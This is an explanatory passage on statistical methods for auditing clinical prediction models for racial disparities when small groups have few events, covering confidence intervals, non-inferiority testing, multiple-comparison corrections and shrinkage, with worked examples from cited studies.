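Some groups have no events. *Preoperative Mortality Risk Prediction and Equity* (Hall, Warzecha and colleagues, 2026) tested POSPOM, a score that predicts death after surgery from a patient's age, type of operation and 15 existing conditions. Only 12 of the 17,262 patients, drawn from a large American research database, died within 30 days. Among the 536 patients who had the riskiest operations, the deaths were distributed as follows.

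| Group | Patients | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| White | 348 | 4 |
| Black | 61 | 2 |
| Other races | 118 | 0 |
| Asian | 9 | 0 |
| Hispanic, of any race | 72 | 0 |

POSPOM's sensitivity and AUROC are undefined for a group in which no one died. Sensitivity would be zero divided by zero, and AUROC requires at least one patient who died to compare with the survivors.

When no patients in a group die, the data still limit how high the group's death rate could be. If each patient's risk of death is p, the chance that all n patients survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no deaths is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this risk, which is the 95% upper limit on the death rate, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it applies to any event that occurs in none of the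 n patients.

The limit is 2.5% for the 118 patients of other races, more than twice the 1.1% death rate for all high-risk patients, and 4.2% for the 72 Hispanic patients. For the nine Asian patients the rule gives 33%, but the approximation is poor below about 30 patients, and the exact limit is 28%. The lack of deaths in these groups is therefore not evidence that their patients were safer or that the score works well for them.

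The same reasoning applies when a model catches every event in a group. If it flagged all 30 events, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. In the P-WIN trial, the model detected all four cases in which a patient was put on a machine that oxygenates the blood. The exact upper limit on its miss rate for these cases is 53%, so the model could miss half of such events in future despite a reported sensitivity of 100%.

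Few events also make it easy to overinterpret a difference. Hall and colleagues note that among high-risk patients, the death rate was about three times as high for Black patients as for White patients (3.3% and 1.1%), and suggest that POSPOM may understate Black patients' risk. But if the six deaths had fallen at random among the 409 Black and White patients, at least two would have been Black patients about 22% of the time. One fewer death among Black patients would have lowered their rate to 1.6%.

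A difference in death rates also does not establish a difference in the score's performance. To show that the score understates risk in one group, the researchers would have to compare that group's observed and predicted deaths. They acknowledge that they cannot answer the question with their data and call for larger studies.

### How many events are enough?

A common rule of thumb is that a study testing a prediction model needs at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) regard these numbers as only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the patients. They recommend choosing an acceptable width for each confidence interval and calculating the sample size from that.

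Their example is the ISARIC 4C model of deterioration in patients admitted with COVID-19, 43% of whom have the event. They calculated the number of events needed for three measures:

- 149 events for an AUROC interval 0.1 wide
- 182 events for an O:E interval 0.22 wide
- 408 events for a calibration slope interval 0.3 wide

Estimating the calibration slope usually requires the most events, because the slope describes how well the model works across the whole range of predicted risks. More events are needed when patients' predicted risks are similar. In the 2021 paper, the same approach gave a required sample of 9,835 patients with 177 events for a model of heart valve failure and, with a stricter target for precision, 2,407 patients with 529 events for a model of deep vein thrombosis.

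The 2024 paper also simulated 100 studies of the COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, in which the model was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with predicted risks below 5%, the measured frequency of deterioration still ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies. An auditor who saw only one of these studies could easily conclude that the model was badly calibrated.

An auditor who expects a sensitivity of 80% needs about 61 events to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, and about 246 to estimate it to within 5.

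These requirements are for a single population, but a fairness audit has to meet them in every group it compares. If a group makes up 8% of patients and has the same event rate as patients overall, 408 events in that group would require about 5,100 events overall. A single hospital may not have enough events to audit a small group.

*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to building a model. It uses records of 20,413 intensive care patients in Boston, 17% of whom developed acute kidney injury within two days. By the usual criteria for the overall population, 511 patients would be enough to build a model with nine predictors. But a random sample of 511 would include only about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients. If 17% of each group developed kidney injury, the groups would have about seven, three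 and two events, respectively.

The researchers then calculated that, with 511 patients and a model that did not use ethnicity, the 95% interval around a patient's predicted risk would be 17 percentage points wide on average for both White and Asian patients. Adding ethnicity raised the recommended minimum to 795 patients, and the average widths at that size differed considerably between groups.

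| Ethnicity | Average width of the interval around a patient's predicted risk | Average probability of being placed on the wrong side of a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| White | 13 points | 10% |
| Black | 24 points | 13% |
| Hispanic | 29 points | 16% |
| Asian | 35 points | 19% |

The model without ethnicity appears equally precise for both groups because it uses one set of weights estimated from all patients, so predictions for Asian patients benefit from the data on White patients. Pooling the data is an advantage only if patients with the same inputs have the same risk regardless of ethnicity.

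An audit is meant to check that assumption, so the auditor cannot rely on it and has to measure performance in Asian patients from events in Asian patients. Even the full dataset, with 508 Asian patients, would provide only about 86 such events if their risk were average, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. A developer who leaves race out of a model can therefore build it with far fewer patients from a small group than an auditor needs to test it.

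### What a clean result means

Roy and colleagues point out that an audit can find no significant disparity for three reasons: there is no disparity, the auditor looked for its cause in the wrong variables, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. Readers can't tell which reason applies if the auditor reports only the verdict.

Their experiments illustrate the problem of small groups. They used synthetic data on 16 diseases with built-in disparities. They divided patients in 15 ways, such as by race, age or access to food, and for each division measured the largest gap between two groups in either sensitivity or false positive rate. They also calculated a minimum detectable difference from the number of events in the smallest group.

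| Patients divided by | Average largest gap | Events in the smallest group | Minimum detectable difference | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Access to food | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by access to food, but it was significant for fewer diseases because some racial groups had so few events. The audit found no significant gap by age or sex for any disease. It would usually have detected a gap of 15 points or more between the sexes, because the smaller group had 149 events, but it could have missed a gap by age twice that size.

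When the researchers divided patients by both race and insurance, the smallest group had an average of three events, and the minimum detectable difference was 102 points. Since no gap can exceed 100 points, a test on that group could not have reliably detected a gap of any size.

These figures come from synthetic data, so they do not indicate how large disparities are in real hospitals. The paper's separate table of sample sizes is also a poor basis for planning a study, because two of its figures are incompatible. For 8,000 patients per group, it lists a minimum detectable difference of 1.6 points but only 73% power to detect a gap of 5 points.

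People often mistake "not significant" for "fair" because a significance test starts from the assumption that there is no disparity. The test can provide evidence against that assumption, but a nonsignificant result is not evidence that the assumption is true. A P value of .07 also does not mean that the model has a 7% probability of being fair or a 93% probability of being unfair.

A rule that passes every model without a statistically significant disparity would also reward hospitals for having little data. In the invented hospital, a model with a true 15-point disparity would pass about 60% of the time with 20 events in the small group and about 20% of the time with 100. A hospital could improve its chance of passing by running the audit early or by splitting a group into categories too small to test.

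Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the number of events in the smallest group and the minimum detectable difference next to every result. A confidence interval for the disparity itself is even more useful, because it shows which disparities the data rule out. For P-WIN, it would have shown that the trial could not exclude a 50-point gap in sensitivity between White and Black patients.

Reporting uncertainty does not reduce it, but shrinkage sometimes can, by borrowing information from other groups. Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof by passing a model only if the data rule out a disparity larger than a preset limit.

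## How can a disparity be bounded from few events?

Twenty events are too few to tell a 5-point disparity from a 15-point one, but they can rule out a very large disparity. The upper end of a confidence interval for the difference between two groups is the largest disparity consistent with the data. An auditor can calculate the interval from four counts: the events the model flagged and missed in each group. When any of these counts is small, the choice of formula matters, and the formula in most introductory textbooks is the least reliable.

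### Intervals for one group

The textbook interval used earlier for the invented hospital, called the simple normal or Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It fails badly when the model flags nearly all of a group's events or nearly none. If the model flags 20 out of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 20 events were enough to prove that the model never misses one.

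Wilson's interval avoids this by using the standard error that each possible true sensitivity would produce. It contains every value for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors. With E events, an observed sensitivity of s, and z = 1.96, its ends are:

[ s + z²/(2E) ± z × √( s(1 − s)/E + z²/(4E²) ) ] / (1 + z²/E)

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of flagged events. Its lower end is the true sensitivity at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of flagging at least as many events as it did, and its upper end is the true sensitivity at which it would have a 2.5% chance of flagging that many or fewer.

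| Events flagged | Simple normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 44% to 97% |
| 13 of 20 | 44% to 86% | 43% to 82% | 41% to 85% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 86% | 74% to 85% | 74% to 85% |

A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. For a group with 20 events and a true sensitivity of 80%, the simple interval contains it 92% of the time, the Wilson interval 96%, and the exact interval 98%.

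The simple 95% interval does not become steadily more reliable as the sample grows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true proportion is 50%, the interval contains it 95.1% of the time with 17 observations, but only 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. When the true proportion is 20%, the figure is 94.6% with 30 observations and 92.8% with 98, and the same figures apply to a sensitivity of 80%. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend Wilson's interval or the very similar Bayesian Jeffreys interval.

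Wilson's interval has its own weakness when the true sensitivity is very close to 100%. If the model flags 19 of 20 events, the interval ends at 99.1%. A model whose true sensitivity is just above that will miss at least one of 20 events about 16% of the time, and each time the interval will exclude the true sensitivity. The exact interval never falls below 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary. Wilson's is a sensible default for an audit. The exact interval is safer if the hospital wants to claim that a model misses almost no events.

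All three intervals can be too narrow when some patients have several events each, as in the P-WIN trial.

### Newcombe's interval for a difference

Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals of two groups. Let s₁ be the large group's sensitivity, with Wilson limits l₁ and u₁, and let s₂, l₂ and u₂ be the same values for the small group. The disparity is D = s₁ − s₂, and its interval runs from

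D − √[ (s₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − s₂)² ]

to

D + √[ (u₁ − s₁)² + (s₂ − l₂)² ]

The disparity is largest when the large group's true sensitivity is near the top of its interval and the small group's is near the bottom, so the upper end of the disparity's interval uses the distances from the two groups' estimates to those limits. Squaring and adding the distances allows for how unlikely it is that both estimates are that far off at once.

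In the invented hospital, the model flagged 160 of 200 events in the large group (80%, Wilson interval 73.9% to 85.0%) and 13 of 20 in the small group (65%, 43.3% to 81.9%). In percentage points, the ends are:

- Lower: 15 − √(6.1² + 16.9²) = 15 − 18 = −3
- Upper: 15 + √(5.0² + 21.7²) = 15 + 22 = 37

The true disparity could therefore be anywhere from about 3 points in the small group's favour to 37 points against it. The audit rules out a 40-point disparity against the small group but not a 30-point one. The simple formula gave the same upper end here, but its lower end was 7 points in the small group's favour, which exaggerated how much the model might favour that group.

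Newcombe compared eleven methods in 1998 and recommended this one, according to NCSS's statistical software manual, *Two Proportions*. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015) found it comparable in coverage and precision to the Miettinen–Nurminen interval, a common alternative. With larger counts, the choice makes little difference. An example in PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* has 36 successes out of 154 in one group and 12 out of 77 in the other. The simple interval runs from −2.7 to 18.3 percentage points, Newcombe's from −3.6 to 17.5 and Miettinen–Nurminen's from −3.6 to 17.8.

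Two groups' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference between them excludes zero, so checking for overlap can't replace calculating that interval. If the model had flagged 12 of the small group's events instead of 13, the small group's interval would have been 39% to 78%, which still overlaps the large group's, but Newcombe's interval for the disparity would have been 1 to 42 percentage points.

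### Non-inferiority testing

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the disparity is unacceptably large, unlike an ordinary significance test. The auditor first sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest tolerable disparity. The model passes for a group only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the disparity is below this margin.

The test is usually one-sided at the 5% level, with 1.645 in place of 1.96, because only a disparity against the small group matters. For the invented hospital, this gives an upper limit of 34 points, so the model fails the test with a margin of 10 points. However, the corresponding lower limit is −1 point, so the data do not establish a disparity either. The P-WIN trial would have been similarly inconclusive at any plausible margin.

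A group with 20 events has little chance of passing even if the model works equally well for everyone. If the model flags 160 of the large group's 200 events, it must flag at least 18 of the small group's 20 to bring the upper limit below 10 points. With a true sensitivity of 80%, the chance of that is only about 21%.

The number of events required depends on the margin, the sensitivity and the desired power. If both groups have the same true sensitivity s and the comparison group is unlimited, the small group needs approximately:

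E = (1.645 + 0.842)² × s × (1 − s) / margin²

Here 1.645 corresponds to the 5% test and 0.842 to 80% power. With a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 10 points, E = 6.18 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 99 events. A real comparison group adds its own uncertainty, as the last column shows.

| Margin | Events in the small group, unlimited comparison group | Events in the small group, 200 events in the comparison group |
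|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 396 | No number is enough |
| 10 points | 99 | 196 |
| 15 points | 44 | 57 |
| 20 points | 25 | 29 |

With a 5-point margin, collecting more data on the small group alone could never give the test 80% power, because the estimate for the large group, based on 200 events, is already too uncertain.

These figures also assume no true disparity. If the true sensitivity were 77% in the small group and 80% in an unlimited comparison group, the 3-point disparity would be within a 10-point margin, but the small group would need about 224 events to pass with the same power.

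### Setting the margin

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, say that how large a disparity is tolerable depends on the legal, ethical or application context. Statistics cannot determine it. In a hospital, the clinicians who respond to the alerts and patients from the groups concerned are probably best placed to decide, since they know the consequences of a missed event. The auditor can help by expressing the margin as a number of missed events. For a group with 20 events a year, a 10-point margin means tolerating up to two more missed events a year than if the model worked as well for that group as for everyone else.

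Whoever chooses the margin has to do so before seeing the results by race, because the choice can determine the verdict. In the Pennsylvania audit, the 95% interval for the extra share of deaths that the model missed among Black patients was 2.3 to 7.8 percentage points. With a 10-point margin, the model passes. With a 5-point margin, the audit is inconclusive, and with a 2-point margin, the model fails.

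Choosing the margin after seeing the results invalidates the test's error rate. With a margin fixed in advance, a model whose true disparity equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing. If the auditor always sets the margin just above the upper limit of the confidence interval, every model passes. An auditor with no margin agreed in advance can still publish the interval, which is valid without one, and let readers compare it with the largest disparity they would accept.

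Checking only whether the estimate falls below a limit is much more lenient than a non-inferiority test. The Californian prison study, for example, treated a difference in sensitivity of less than 10 points as acceptable. If the true disparity were exactly 10 points, the estimate would fall below that limit about half the time.

### Many groups at once

In an audit of many groups, some of the 95% intervals will probably miss the true value. Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that all of them contain their true values 95% of the time. To get them with the Bonferroni correction, an auditor making five comparisons calculates a 99% interval for each. The invented hospital's interval, which ran from −3 to 37 points, then runs from −7 to 44. For 20 comparisons, each interval has to be about 54% wider than usual, and each group would need about 2.4 times as many events to restore the usual width.

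*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that allows for overlap between groups, such as Black patients and Black women. The method resamples the whole dataset with the bootstrap and finds the largest estimation error across all groups in each resample. The 95th percentile of these largest errors determines every group's bound. Because errors in overlapping groups tend to occur together, the bounds are tighter than those from Bonferroni, which treats every comparison as a separate chance to be wrong.

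Small groups make disparities hard to bound because their estimates vary so much. If the method used raw errors, the smallest groups would make every group's bound too wide. When Cherian and Candès weighted errors by group size, the bounds for small groups became too wide to be useful. They therefore rescale the errors so that, for groups above a chosen share of the data, a bound's width depends on the square root of group size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. This makes the bounds for the largest groups somewhat wider.

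The guarantee holds only in large samples. In one set of simulations, the rescaled bounds were all correct 84% of the time with 100 observations and 88% with 1,600, short of the intended 90%. For an audit of four or five separate racial groups with few events, Newcombe's intervals with a Bonferroni correction are simpler and probably safer.

The right correction also depends on which mistake is worse. Cherian and Candès distinguish certifying that a model performs adequately for a group from flagging a group for which it performs badly. They regard a false certificate as more serious than a false flag, so they limit the chance of issuing any false certificates, but for flags they limit only the expected share that are false. They tested flagging on COMPAS, an American algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Using data on 6,781 people, they looked for groups whose false positive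 rate was at least 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. They mainly flagged defendants under 25, including young African-American defendants.

Tang and colleagues are more concerned about wrongly declaring a model unfair. They propose a formal test that limits false declarations that a disparity exceeds the tolerance, and more sensitive early-warning tests that miss fewer real problems but raise more false alarms. Only a non-inferiority test can provide evidence that a model is fair; failing to prove a violation with the formal test does not.

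A hospital that wants to claim its model is within the margin for every group doesn't need to correct for multiple non-inferiority tests, because a single failure blocks the claim. But if five groups each have an independent 80% chance of passing, all five will pass only about a third of the time.

### Size-adaptive testing

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) bases the choice of test on the amount of data. Its main measure is the difference in the share of people who get a favourable prediction, but the method also works for sensitivity. To compare sensitivity, the auditor counts flagged and missed events in the group and in everyone else. The auditor uses a simple normal interval if all four counts are at least 30, and a Bayesian calculation otherwise.

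The Bayesian calculation starts from a flat prior, which treats every combination of the four underlying probabilities as equally plausible, and updates it with the counts. The next step is to draw thousands of plausible sets of probabilities and calculate the disparity for each. The middle 95% of these disparities form a credible interval, and an interval that excludes zero counts as a violation. In the invented hospital, the smallest count is seven, so the auditor would use this Bayesian version. Its interval is about −3 to 37 points, almost the same as the one from Newcombe's method.

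Switching to a Bayesian interval matters most in tiny groups. One group in the researchers' census data had only two people. The simple interval for the difference in favourable predictions ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which looks extremely precise, and the bootstrap gave the same range. The Bayesian interval with a flat prior ran from −19 to 49 points. But with two people the prior largely determines the result, and the interval shrank to between −24 and 1 point when the researchers used a prior based on their training data.

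The Bayesian test can also raise more false alarms than intended. Suppose the model misses 30% of events in every group. By the researchers' calculations, the test finds a significant disadvantage in a group with ten events if the model misses six or more of them, and a significant advantage if it misses none. One of these results would occur by chance about 7.5% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

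Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2024) prefer confidence intervals to Bayesian models in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. They accept that Bayesian models may estimate fairness measures more accurately, but argue that the models do not permit the same statistical analysis and ethical evaluation.

### The resolution limit

A gap of a given size cannot be statistically significant below a certain number of events, however accurate the records are. Ferrara and colleagues call this the resolution limit. If the comparison group is unlimited in size and the model's sensitivity in that group is 80%, an observed gap of 10 points needs about 62 events to reach significance, 15 points needs 28, and 20 points needs 16.

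Some groups are too small for any gap to be distinguished from chance. The minimum size is highest when the model misses most events overall, because a run of misses in one group is then unsurprising. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 90% of all predictions are unfavourable, a group whose predictions are all unfavourable needs at least 35 people to show a disparity. Epic's End-of-Life Index missed 73% of events in Stanford's oncology audit. By the same calculation, a group whose events were all missed would need at least 11 events, even if the overall rate were known exactly.

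An audit that reaches the limit may still be inadequate. With 28 events, it would detect a true 15-point disparity as statistically significant only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below 15 points as above it.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) applies the same idea to training. Developers can make a model fairer by adding a penalty for disparities between groups, but in small groups the penalty may act on differences that are due to chance. The paper's method, SAFER, almost removes the penalty for groups whose disparity is not statistically significant, though a small term still applies to every group.

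The paper also proposes a score called the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. The invented hospital's 15-point disparity scores 0, while the 4.9-point disparity in the Pennsylvania audit scores 2.3.

The researchers tested SAFER on synthetic data with a planted 15-point gap in sensitivity. The gap was significant about 9% of the time when a group had 5 events, 52% when it had 30 and 95% when it had 120. A score of zero therefore provides very little information about a group with five events. The researchers acknowledge that SAFER will leave some real disparities in small groups uncorrected. They recommend treating these groups as unresolved and publishing their raw disparities, intervals, event counts and minimum detectable differences alongside the score. If someone suspects harm in a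 group too small to test, the researchers would look at other evidence, such as which inputs the model uses and how race might affect the outcome.

### Does requiring significance neglect small groups?

One objection to all these tests is that they miss unfairness to small groups more often than to large ones, and this is true of ordinary significance tests. With 5,000 events in each of two groups and a sensitivity of about 80%, a 2-point disparity is significant, while the invented hospital's 15-point disparity is not. Ferrara and colleagues criticise an earlier measure for giving little weight to unfairness in small groups, because it multiplies each disparity by the group's share of the population. But their own test also needs a larger disparity to report a violation in a smaller group.

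They would presumably reply that acting on noise does not help small groups either, and the SAFER experiments give this some support. On a German credit dataset with almost no significant disparities, the method's predictions stayed accurate. Without the significance requirement, a strong penalty made the predictions about as poor as giving everyone a 50% chance.

In the smallest synthetic groups with a planted gap, an ordinary penalty reduced the average gap by 9.0 points in the training data but by only 3.7 points in new data. SAFER reduced it by 9.8 and 7.1 points, with a similar loss of accuracy. This is encouraging, but every affected group had the same planted gap, so correcting it in larger groups may have helped correct it in the smaller ones. That might not happen with a problem found in only one small group.

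An audit can require less evidence to investigate a disparity than to declare one. Suppose a hospital investigates whenever a group's measured sensitivity is at least 10 points below the 80% in the large group. With 20 events, this rule would catch a true 15-point disparity about 75% of the time, compared with 40% for the significance test. It would also raise a false alarm for about 20% of groups with no disparity, compared with 3%. The extra false alarms seem acceptable if the next step is to review the missed cases, but not if it is to withdraw the model.

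Non-inferiority testing answers the objection more directly, because a small group's lack of data can no longer help the model pass. But with 20 events, the hypothetical hospital's model would fail the test about 79% of the time even if it worked equally well for both groups. A hospital that treated every failure as proof of unfairness would reject most fair models because of its smallest groups, including models that help patients in those groups.

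## Can evidence be borrowed from other groups, unlabelled records or other hospitals?

An auditor with too few events in a small group can add information from other racial groups, from patients whose outcomes nobody has checked, or from other hospitals. Each source makes the estimate more precise but relies on an assumption. If that assumption is false, the result is a narrow interval around the wrong value.

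### Shrinkage across groups

Shrinkage pulls a group's noisy estimate towards the value that other groups suggest. A simple version uses a beta prior, which describes how plausible each possible sensitivity is before the auditor sees the group's data. A prior with parameters a and b carries the same weight as a flagged events and b missed ones. If the model then flags k of the group's E events, the estimate is:

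(a + k) / (a + b + E)

In the invented hospital, the model flagged 13 of 20 events in the small group (65%) and 80% of events in the large group. Suppose the auditor chooses a prior equivalent to 20 events, 80% of them flagged, so that a = 16 and b = 4. The small group's estimated sensitivity becomes (16 + 13) / (20 + 20) = 72.5%, and the apparent disparity halves from 15 to 7.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the small group's sensitivity narrows from 43%–82% to 58%–85%.

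Whether 72.5% is a better estimate than 65% depends on the true sensitivity. If that is 80%, shrinkage halves the typical (root mean squared) error, from 8.9 points to 4.5. But if the model misses half of the group's events, the shrunken estimate averages 65%, and the typical error rises from 11 points to 16. The 95% interval then contains the true value only 59% of the time.

With this prior, shrinkage reduces the typical error if the true sensitivity is between about 61% and 91%. It therefore helps when the disparity is small or moderate, but it increases the typical error when the disparity exceeds about 19 points, which is when a hospital most needs to know about it.

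A hierarchical model replaces the hand-picked prior with one estimated from all the groups. It assumes that their true sensitivities vary around a common mean with a standard deviation of τ. If SE is the standard error of a group's own estimate, the group's shrunken estimate is:

w × own estimate + (1 − w) × common mean, where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

The small group's standard error is 10.7 points, so its own data would get 18% of the weight if τ were 5 points and 47% if τ were 10. An audit of four or five racial groups can hardly distinguish between these values, so the auditor's prior for τ largely determines the result. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, likewise note that in clinical trials a variable with two to five categories provides little information about how much the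 categories differ.

Shrinkage also assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the auditor has no reason to expect the prediction model to work worse for one group than for another. This is often doubtful for race. If a deterioration model relies on oximeters that read too high in Black patients, the auditor already has a reason to expect lower sensitivity in that group. Wolbers and colleagues suggest that analysts might leave a subgroup's effect unshrunken when there is a strong reason to expect a drug to work differently in that subgroup, and an auditor could treat such a racial group the same way.

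### Structured regression

When auditors combine race with other characteristics, each group soon has few events. In an intensive-care mortality audit, *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% for Black patients, based on 41 deaths. One of the smaller groups, defined by ethnicity, gender and insurance, had five deaths, so catching or missing one changed its sensitivity by 20 percentage points. Across 30 such groups, sensitivity ranged from 33% to 100%, and much of that range may be noise.

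Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, developed a method for this problem. It first calculates the raw measure Z for each group, then fits a regression that predicts Z from the group's race, age band, sex and average clinical characteristics. Each group also has a term of its own, so the regression can reproduce every raw estimate exactly. The fit minimises:

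sum over groups of (fitted value − Z)² / variance of Z + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients

The method returns the raw estimates when λ is zero and gives every group the same average when λ is very large. The researchers choose λ by cross-validation, which tests each value on data left out of the fit. The estimate for elderly Hispanic women can borrow from data on other elderly patients, other Hispanic patients and other women.

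They tested the method on records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals between 1998 and 2008. They trained a model to predict readmission within 30 days and treated its performance on 73,988 admissions as its true performance. They then drew samples of 5,000 and divided them into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and there were six Hispanic women over 80.

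Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer, but two older and simpler shrinkage methods did about as well. The main advantage of structured regression was a reliable way to calculate confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to having about 56% more events. That would be useful, but an estimate from 20 events would still be only as precise as a standard one from about 31.

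The researchers found no detectable variation in sensitivity between groups and concluded that the samples were too small to show whether sensitivity differed. The method also estimates each group's variance from its number of patients, although the number of events would be a better basis for sensitivity.

The method's second test used 4,282 recordings of 105 people to compare error rates in speech recognition. When the researchers treated the recordings as independent, they found an extra effect for particular combinations of race and gender. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the evidence for it disappeared. Treating repeated admissions of the same patient as independent can mislead a hospital audit in the same way.

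Later work suggests that shrinkage alone may add little. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded answers for each. The raw estimates were typically off by 8.2 points, and shrinking them towards a common mean barely reduced this error. The error fell to 5.9 points when they added a good predictor of which questions the model would get right and borrowed most heavily from similar tasks. With weaker predictors, it was 7.0 to 7.2 points.

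The study used exam questions, not patients, but its result is plausible for hospitals too. A group's mix of predicted risks might help predict its sensitivity, because differences in that mix can by themselves produce a gap between groups. The paper also gives a way to choose between raw and shrunken estimates using only the labelled sample.

Adaptive methods are designed to borrow less when groups differ. In simulated educational assessments, *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that heavy borrowing increased the error for very small groups that differed from the source of the borrowed data. Its adaptive method gave somewhat less precise estimates, but its intervals understated the uncertainty less. With very few events, though, no method can reliably detect whether a group differs.

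### Evidence from clinical trials

The best recent comparison of shrinkage methods concerns how well a drug works in subgroups of a trial, not how well a prediction model performs. The statistical problem is similar because in both cases researchers want an estimate for every subgroup, and some subgroups have few events.

Wolbers and colleagues give an example from GALLIUM, a trial of two treatments for follicular lymphoma in 1,202 patients. The hazard ratio compares the rate of progression or death between treatments, and a value below 1 favours the newer one. It was 0.66 overall but 1.17 in the lowest-risk patients, who had only 40 events (95% interval 0.63 to 2.19). Shrinkage within the risk classification alone changed the estimate for these patients to 0.89, 0.78 or 0.72, depending on the prior. All three values suggest benefit, whereas the raw estimate suggests harm, and we cannot tell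 from the trial's data which is right.

The researchers simulated trials, in which the true drug effects are known. The trials had 1,000 patients, 247 events and 25 overlapping subgroups. In one scenario, the drug worked overall but had no effect in a subgroup containing 30% of the patients. The table shows the results for that subgroup, with average estimates converted from a logarithmic scale.

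| Method | Average estimated hazard ratio (truth 1.00) | 95% intervals that contained the truth | Trials in which this subgroup looked worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.00 | 95% | 51% |
| One classification at a time, weak shrinkage | 0.91 | 93% | 63% |
| One classification at a time, strong shrinkage | 0.80 | 82% | 67% |
| All classifications together, strong shrinkage | 0.79 | 73% | 65% |
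| Overall result applied to everyone | 0.68 | 15% | – |

Strong shrinkage made an ineffective treatment appear to reduce events by a fifth. But every shrinkage method was better than the raw estimates at identifying the subgroup that did not benefit, because small subgroups were less likely to look worst by chance. Across all the simulations, shrinkage reduced overall error by 8% to 43%.

Raw intervals also did badly for whichever subgroup looked worst, containing the true value 81% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for shrinkage intervals. An auditor who scans many groups and reports the most alarming one faces the same problem. If these results carry over to model performance, shrunken estimates are better for deciding which of many groups to investigate first, while raw estimates are safer for bounding the disparity in a group the auditor named in advance.

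### Showing both estimates

Wolbers and colleagues recommend showing shrunken estimates alongside the raw ones and repeating the analysis with different priors, and a hospital audit should do both. The results for the invented hospital would look like this, with every prior centred on 80%.

| Weight of the prior | Estimated sensitivity in the small group | 95% interval | Disparity from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
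| None (raw estimate) | 65% | 43% to 82% | 15 points |
| 5 events | 68% | 49% to 84% | 12 points |
| 20 events | 72.5% | 58% to 85% | 7.5 points |
| 80 events | 77% | 68% to 85% | 3 points |

The reassuring result in the last row comes mostly from the prior. Readers who saw only that row might think the hospital had solved its problem of too few events. With a prior worth 100 events, the model would pass a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin, assuming sensitivity in the large group was exactly 80%. A hospital should therefore base any such test on the raw counts, using Newcombe's interval, unless everyone concerned agreed on the prior beforehand.

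### Patients whose outcome nobody has checked

Sometimes a hospital has a prediction for every patient but knows the outcome for only a few, because someone has to read the notes to establish it. A semi-supervised audit uses both the patients with known outcomes (labelled) and the rest (unlabelled). It doesn't help if the hospital already knows every outcome, as is usual for deaths on the ward, because there are no unlabelled patients to add.

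*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) shows how many labelled patients an ordinary audit can need. Suppose 20% of patients belong to the smaller group, 20% of each group have the event, and the model's sensitivity is 95% in one group and 90% in the other. Measuring that 5-point gap to within 1 point requires about 96,000 labelled patients, including about 3,800 in the smaller group who have the event.

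Their method uses the labelled patients to learn how the model's scores correspond to actual risks in each group, then applies those corrected risks to the unlabelled patients. Each group's correction is estimated partly from the other groups' data, so the method also involves shrinkage. They tested it on datasets about income, credit, marketing, promotion and reoffending, with models that did not use race. For one reoffending model, estimates of the racial gap in sensitivity were off by an average of 7.6 points with 200 labelled people alone, and by 2.5 points when unlabelled people were added.

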